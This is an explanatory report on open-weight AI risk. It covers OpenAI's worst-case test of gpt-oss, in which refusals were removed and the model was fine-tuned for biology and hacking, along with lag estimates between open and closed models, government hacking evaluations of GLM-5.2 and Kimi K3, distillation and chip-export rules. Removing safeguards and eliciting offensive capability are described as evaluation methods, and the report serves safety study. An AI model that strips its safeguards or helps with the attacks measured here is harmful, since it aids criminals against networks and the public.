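Most developers had assessed open-weight models by checking how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

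OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own training system. They compared it with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

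The training improved the model's biology results considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that experts seldom write down, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

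The altered model generally scored highest of the open-weight models on biology, but often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and did slightly better than DeepSeek on laboratory procedures. On a new test of troubleshooting, even the original gpt-oss scored clearly higher than rival models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

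The hacking training made little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, but the improvement could have been chance, and the model still scored below o3. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the original model would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. That many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but someone searching for flaws in downloaded code could fail that often without being noticed.

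OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models as it had gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance. But for biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get from a closed model by tricking it. If attackers could get much less than that in practice, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison with o3 suggests.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan for these tests and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR (2025) thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of the most urgent ones. But OpenAI never published clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and was not asked whether OpenAI should release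 the model. Outsiders can therefore check the test scores much better than the decision to release the model.

### What newer models have changed

The results for hacking became outdated fastest. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools and stopping too early. Developers have worked hard to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work and programming. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 could complete about a third of AISI's simulated attack. AISI's network differs from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the change is large. GLM-5.3 goes further and can build complete attacks on software by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

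There is less evidence about biology. OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models of spring 2026 by only a few months, GLM-5.2 may well have passed ChatGPT Agent's level. Nobody seems to have published a study of GLM-5.2 as thorough as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and Z.ai published no safety framework for it.

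If OpenAI released gpt-oss for the first time today, it would add almost no risk, because much more capable models are already free to download. The model would be as dangerous as it was in 2025, but added risk is measured against the models already available.

### The creeping baseline

Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open-weight model increases the chance of a serious attack by 10% relative to the model before it. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues repeats the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight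 release only with earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

Regulators of medical software have a similar problem, known as "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer who keeps updating a diagnostic program. Each update makes the program somewhat worse at either detecting disease or clearing healthy people, and improves the other by half as much. The manufacturer alternates between the two, so the program is worse at both after two updates. A regulator that compared each version only with the last approved version consistently let the program deteriorate. Regulators that required each version to be acceptable against all earlier ones kept the deterioration under control.

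Closed models can raise the baseline too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. But open-weight models usually trail that frontier, so they could become very dangerous without facing those checks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no shared baseline and often compare their models with competitors' models.

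The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such a comparison to rate hacking risk. A model gets a "Limited" rating if it does not materially change the balance between attack and defence, or expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The report describes Beam as a capable assistant for known kinds of attack, but one that cannot carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Unlike that description, the comparison with other models depends on when it is made, because by November 2026 a developer could choose far more capable ones than in August 2025.

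Still, it makes sense for an individual developer to consider marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one closed denies people its benefits and protects almost nobody. The baseline risk can also fall, because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, society's defences change along with the models. But a series of individually reasonable decisions can still add up to an unacceptable total risk.

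One solution is to set a fixed threshold that no release may cross, whatever rivals have published. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its High level as well as against other models. Another solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing what people can do with AI to what they could do without it. A regulator could also compare every new model with what was available on a set date, such as January 2025. The comparison would then include the small increases in risk from earlier releases since that date, instead of treating them as part of a new baseline.

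Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, doesn't show whether withholding the model would help. The model might look very dangerous compared with those tools but add no risk beyond that of the tools already online. A developer deciding whether to release its model therefore needs the marginal comparison, with what is already available. Governments have to decide how much to spend on defences and whether to limit releases generally, and for that they need the total increase over the baseline.

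Fixed thresholds are only useful if developers keep to them and can tell when a model has crossed them. *Silent Revision* (2026) records a developer changing its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a change the company disclosed. Testing is also getting harder. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 extensively but could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that later finds it misjudged the danger can monitor a closed model more closely or withdraw it, but it cannot do either once it has published the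 weights, so it should leave a larger margin for error before publishing them.

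## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though a few are as low as two months or as high as eight. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. Defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download an ability that companies still control. A hospital or a small software firm can use it to judge how much capability it gives up by running an open-weight model itself.

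The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and disagree about when one model has caught up with another.

### How to calculate a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

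By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the previous 29 days. A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was already 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, so anyone who won't use a Chinese model is about three months further behind.

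A lag is different from a score gap, which compares the best open and closed models on a single day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. About a week before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. That release widened the score gap to nine points but did not change GLM-5.2's lag, which is counted from the date GPT-5.4 reached 51.

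A lag can also be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. Kimi took 64 days to match Fable 5.1, but nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will need to match Fable 5.2, the current leader. Extending past trends is risky. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected from the shrinking lags on one index that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

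### Converting points into months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or 7 points, since January 2023. The lag varied a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024 on this index, but was 71 days behind at release on Raschka's. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far.

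Eight points seems like more than four months of progress. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time from a random sample of the test results. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Epoch's 2025 analysis also counted near-ties. It treated DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, even though DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

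The remaining difference of about one month is well within the uncertainty. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the score gap was 7 to 11 points, or between six and more than nine months at the average rate of 14 points a year. This conversion also assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it jumps when a company releases a better model and then stays flat until the next one.

Six months is probably the better estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the frontier in early 2026. Defenders might still plan around four, because an open-weight model could plausibly have caught up by then. The lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. If the frontier speeds up, open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind while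 the score gap grows.

### Comparing the estimates

Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. Together, these figures imply that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5).

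Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open developers took to match the first closed model of each new kind. OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced step-by-step reasoning in September 2024, kept its lead over open models for 8.5 months. Among models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catching up takes half as long with each new kind of model as it did with the previous one. But they have only three kinds to compare, and the result for the latest depends on which closed model they start from.

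Government institutes run their own tests instead of relying on published scores. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, the longest lag in the table below. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with closed ones overall and on hacking alone. The table also includes hacking results from AISI and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It also includes a visual reasoning test from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which models answer questions about photos of half-built furniture.

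| Date | Source | Models and test | How the source matched them | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | Average since January 2023, counting near-ties | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | Ability estimated from all tasks together | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | Average for January to May, counting near-ties | 4 months (6 without near-ties) |
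| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | Closed models with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | Ability estimated from all tasks together | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, agent tasks | Time to pass a leading closed model of late 2025 | 4.8 to 6 months |
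| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | Trends fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Comparison of open and closed models' scores | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking index | When closed models had the same score | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

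CAISI's estimate of eight months in May and Raschka's estimate of two or three months in December are based on different indexes and different models, so together they don't show that the lag fell over the year.

### Public and private tests

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the frontier range from about two to eight months, depending on the test. In yaroslavvb's analysis, it has the smallest gap of any model, at 2.2 months. DeepSeek's published results also implied a lag of about two months. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found it eight months behind overall.

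CAISI estimates ability with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then compares DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability with the trend for American models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

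On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was similar on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles mostly kept from developers, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

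A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A developer can raise its scores on a public test by training the model on similar problems, sometimes without improving it much at anything else. The test questions may also end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI thinks its own index probably understates the lag for these reasons.

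Some of the difference between public and private tests, however, may come from how hard they are rather than from secrecy. The mathematics tests are now so easy for leading models that the scores no longer distinguish between them, whereas PortBench scores still do. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did much worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking challenges, even though the challenges were public.

Developers' own comparisons need particular care. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Even independent tests can fail to measure what makes a model useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic built around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

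### How far behind are open-weight models on hacking?

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest would normally need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

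AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But in October 2026, Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The lag may have grown again after closed models improved sharply in the spring, or the two groups' tests may differ.

AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the improvements in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By late September, GLM-5.3 had matched at least some of them. According to Fasano and colleagues, it could build complete attacks about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

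### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest closed models.

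One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it, along with the fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

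The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used for GLM-5.2. The results were closer to the frontier here, though still some distance from it:

| Result on the simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

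Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That success may matter more than its average result, because a criminal who can keep trying does not need a model that succeeds every time. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack could fail earlier.

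The assessment was preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers would face these safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap in what a criminal could use was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

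### Why a lag can be too long or too short

Testers may not get the best performance out of an open-weight model. Doing so, which researchers call "elicitation", includes finding good instructions, supplying suitable tools and giving the model enough time. AISI did not specially optimise the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated network because the model lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to keep a long plan going. Better supporting software might help with planning.

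Small choices in how a model is tested can change the results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Mistakes in setting up an open-weight model can also make it look worse than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and checked for such mistakes by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results. People can keep improving an open-weight model after release through fine-tuning and better tools, and a test in the first few weeks will miss those improvements.

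Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use, so they can understate the gap when laboratories have stronger models they have not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Adding those 114 days to Raschka's figure of 93 would put the best open-weight model nearly seven months behind what Anthropic's staff can use. This is a rough estimate, because Moonshot must also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before publishing it.

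Which lag matters depends on the question. Someone worried that a few companies are gaining too much power should also compare open-weight models with the models those companies keep for themselves. To estimate what a new open-weight release gives criminals, it makes more sense to compare it with the models they could already use.

### Cost of open and closed models

AISI also compared what models cost to use at their developers' advertised prices. One long attempt at the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference was also large on short tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time:

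| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model with similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

Even if DeepSeek's August price rise had multiplied the whole bill by 4.6, an attempt at the network would still cost less than $6. But these prices are for hosted models, and an attacker who wanted to avoid being watched would have to pay for private hardware.

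AISI compared open-weight models with Anthropic's most expensive models from a few months earlier. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that it chose as the closest American match in both ability and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A customer who does not need the best model can therefore find closed ones at similar prices.

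Both open and closed models also get cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, it falls by roughly half in four or five months, about as long as GLM-5.2 took to match Opus 4.6 on hacking. Most of GLM-5.2's discount could therefore be the normal fall in price over that time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as Opus 4.5, much less than this trend would predict.

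### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

The best open-weight models still need expensive data-centre chips. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier performance reached models that fit on a single consumer graphics card within a year. According to a copy of Epoch's analysis on Longterm Wiki, a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

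People with a good gaming computer could use what had recently been the best AI in the world while keeping their documents at home. They could also use it for crime without renting servers from a company that might notice. Any protection from the need for expensive hardware was therefore likely to last only months longer than the time large open-weight models lagged behind the frontier.

The real delay may be longer than a year. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, and its comparison relied mainly on exam questions and people's ratings of chatbot answers. Those tests are poor measures of whether a small model can work alone for hours, the ability that made the models of 2026 much more useful to programmers and hackers. The finding is also more than a year old, so it does not show when a gaming computer will be able to run a model that matches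 GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

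## How do open weights change the gap between leaders and followers?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use the same model straight away, although they still need the chips to run it if it is large. A release can therefore close the gap in model access between the developer and everyone else, but it does much less to help the developer catch up with the closed leaders.

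The *frontier gap* is between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, and is usually a matter of months. The *developer gap* is between the company that makes the best open-weight model and everyone else who wants one. The *computing gap* is between people who can afford large numbers of AI chips and people who can't.

### How one release affects each gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and for eleven days nobody else could run it. During that time, companies that wanted to run a model on their own computers had to use GLM-5.2 or something weaker. By 27 July, seven providers were offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). The developer gap had closed for anyone who only wanted to use the model, although Moonshot still knew more about how to make the next one.

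The frontier gap narrowed that day only because Kimi K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model. Moonshot came no closer to the leaders, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was as far ahead of Kimi K3 as before. Publishing the weights can narrow the gap further. Other open-weight developers can study Kimi K3 and use what they learn in their own models, or train on its answers without worrying that a company will close their accounts. Customers may also switch from closed models to cheaper open ones, leaving the leaders less money for research. But these effects take months, and the leaders can study Kimi K3 too.

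The release of Kimi K3's weights hardly narrowed the gap in computing power, and it helped cloud companies with spare chips more than universities without any. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte chips even if each weight took up only half a byte. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an estimate that running it well takes racks of Nvidia chips costing $4 million to $6 million each. Most people have to pay a host instead, and most of the seven providers charged the same as Moonshot, the model's developer, at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that even Moonshot ran short of chips and had to pause new subscriptions.

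### Copied methods and talent

Open-weight developers often compete with companies that have ten times their computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether the smaller developers can make up for this disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or using the leaders' models to train their own.

A shortage of chips encourages developers to use them efficiently. According to Stanford HAI, Chinese developers favour "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and Moonshot estimates that the model turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did. But the leaders also have excellent researchers, and more chips for testing ideas. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek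 does, after adjusting for living costs. It thinks the leaders probably invent new methods at least as fast as their poorer rivals.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first, and just knowing that it is possible often helps. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power.

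Published research also spreads quickly between open-weight developers. *Kimi K3*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, traces one of that model's main components to a family of designs introduced in late 2024. By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron models also used related designs. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks Chinese laboratories have an advantage here because they deliberately build on each other's work, whereas researchers in Silicon Valley swap secrets with friends after hours.

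Still, a follower has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model, which might take three months. The leader keeps improving during that time. The leader can also copy the follower, especially if the follower publishes everything. If a published method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times a rival's computing power keeps that tenfold advantage.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, other companies work out how it did this, and the gap shrinks until the next jump.

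### Computing power and capital

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent together. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not for the final training of a model. MiniMax and Z.ai do the same, which suggests that they still need to run many experiments of their own despite copying other companies' discoveries.

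Chinese laboratories have raised far less money for chips and other expenses than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet they are only months behind. Interconnects suggests this is partly because catching up costs less than finding the next big advance, and partly because Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. The second advantage may not last, because customers are now using up those chips, and Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3.

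Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research. If this becomes more important, the gap could grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

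### How distillation works

In strict distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Closed services reveal little or nothing about these probabilities, so outsiders usually train on the text of the teacher's answers instead, which is also called distillation. Anyone with the teacher's weights can use either method, and the teacher's developer cannot detect or prevent it.

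DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model as the teacher for several smaller Qwen models in 2025. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder AIME, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The sizes are in active weights, meaning those the model uses for each token:

| Model | Active weights | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
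| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of R1's ability on the easier mathematics but lost almost a third of its science score. The apparent benefit of distillation therefore depends heavily on the test. Distillation cut the computing power needed for pre-training by more than 99% as measured on MATH, and several-fold as measured on GPQA.

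Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the reason, so distillation alone probably saved less than sixfold. If it made a follower's training four times as efficient, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold, which would help a lot but still leave the leader ahead.

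Developers can get some of this benefit from relatively few answers. About four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. But a model trained this way can do well on familiar tests but less well on other tasks. It also gets less practice at long tasks, which models mostly learn through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of how open-weight developers have kept up so far, but is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows.

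### How much of Kimi K3 came from distillation?

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that he named Fable as a source and alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own improvements to the model's design.

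The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation. The model came close to the best American models on general tests but was far behind them at building attacks on software. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking questions, so a developer that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of programming and general knowledge but little about hacking. This is suggestive, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, so a Chinese developer can evidently acquire the skill despite Anthropic's filters.

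Other observers doubt that distillation accounts for much. Interconnects concludes that it contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot solved many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also did not think distillation could explain away the model's performance. Ball had little reason to play distillation down, since OpenAI is one of the companies that complain about it. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that distillation clearly contributed but explains nowhere near all of the performance, and that a model that large should be good anyway.

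Fable's release date also limits what it could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable in June, only about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have used them in the long pre-training of a 2.8-trillion-weight model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that Chinese developers reportedly ran into trouble when it became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic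 shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). In September, Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

These reports rely on anonymous sources and on companies with an interest in the answer. But developers would probably not go to so much trouble for something that hardly helped. Distillation seems to save followers time and money, and Kimi K3 probably owes some of its polish to it. But distillation doesn't explain how Moonshot trained such a large model.

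### The November 2026 chip-access rule

Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies could still rent advanced AI chips from data centres abroad, even though the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. Chips rented abroad were reportedly crucial to Kimi K3 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026). According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

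According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a chip supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked buildings.

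Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule is interim, and the government is taking comments until 19 January.

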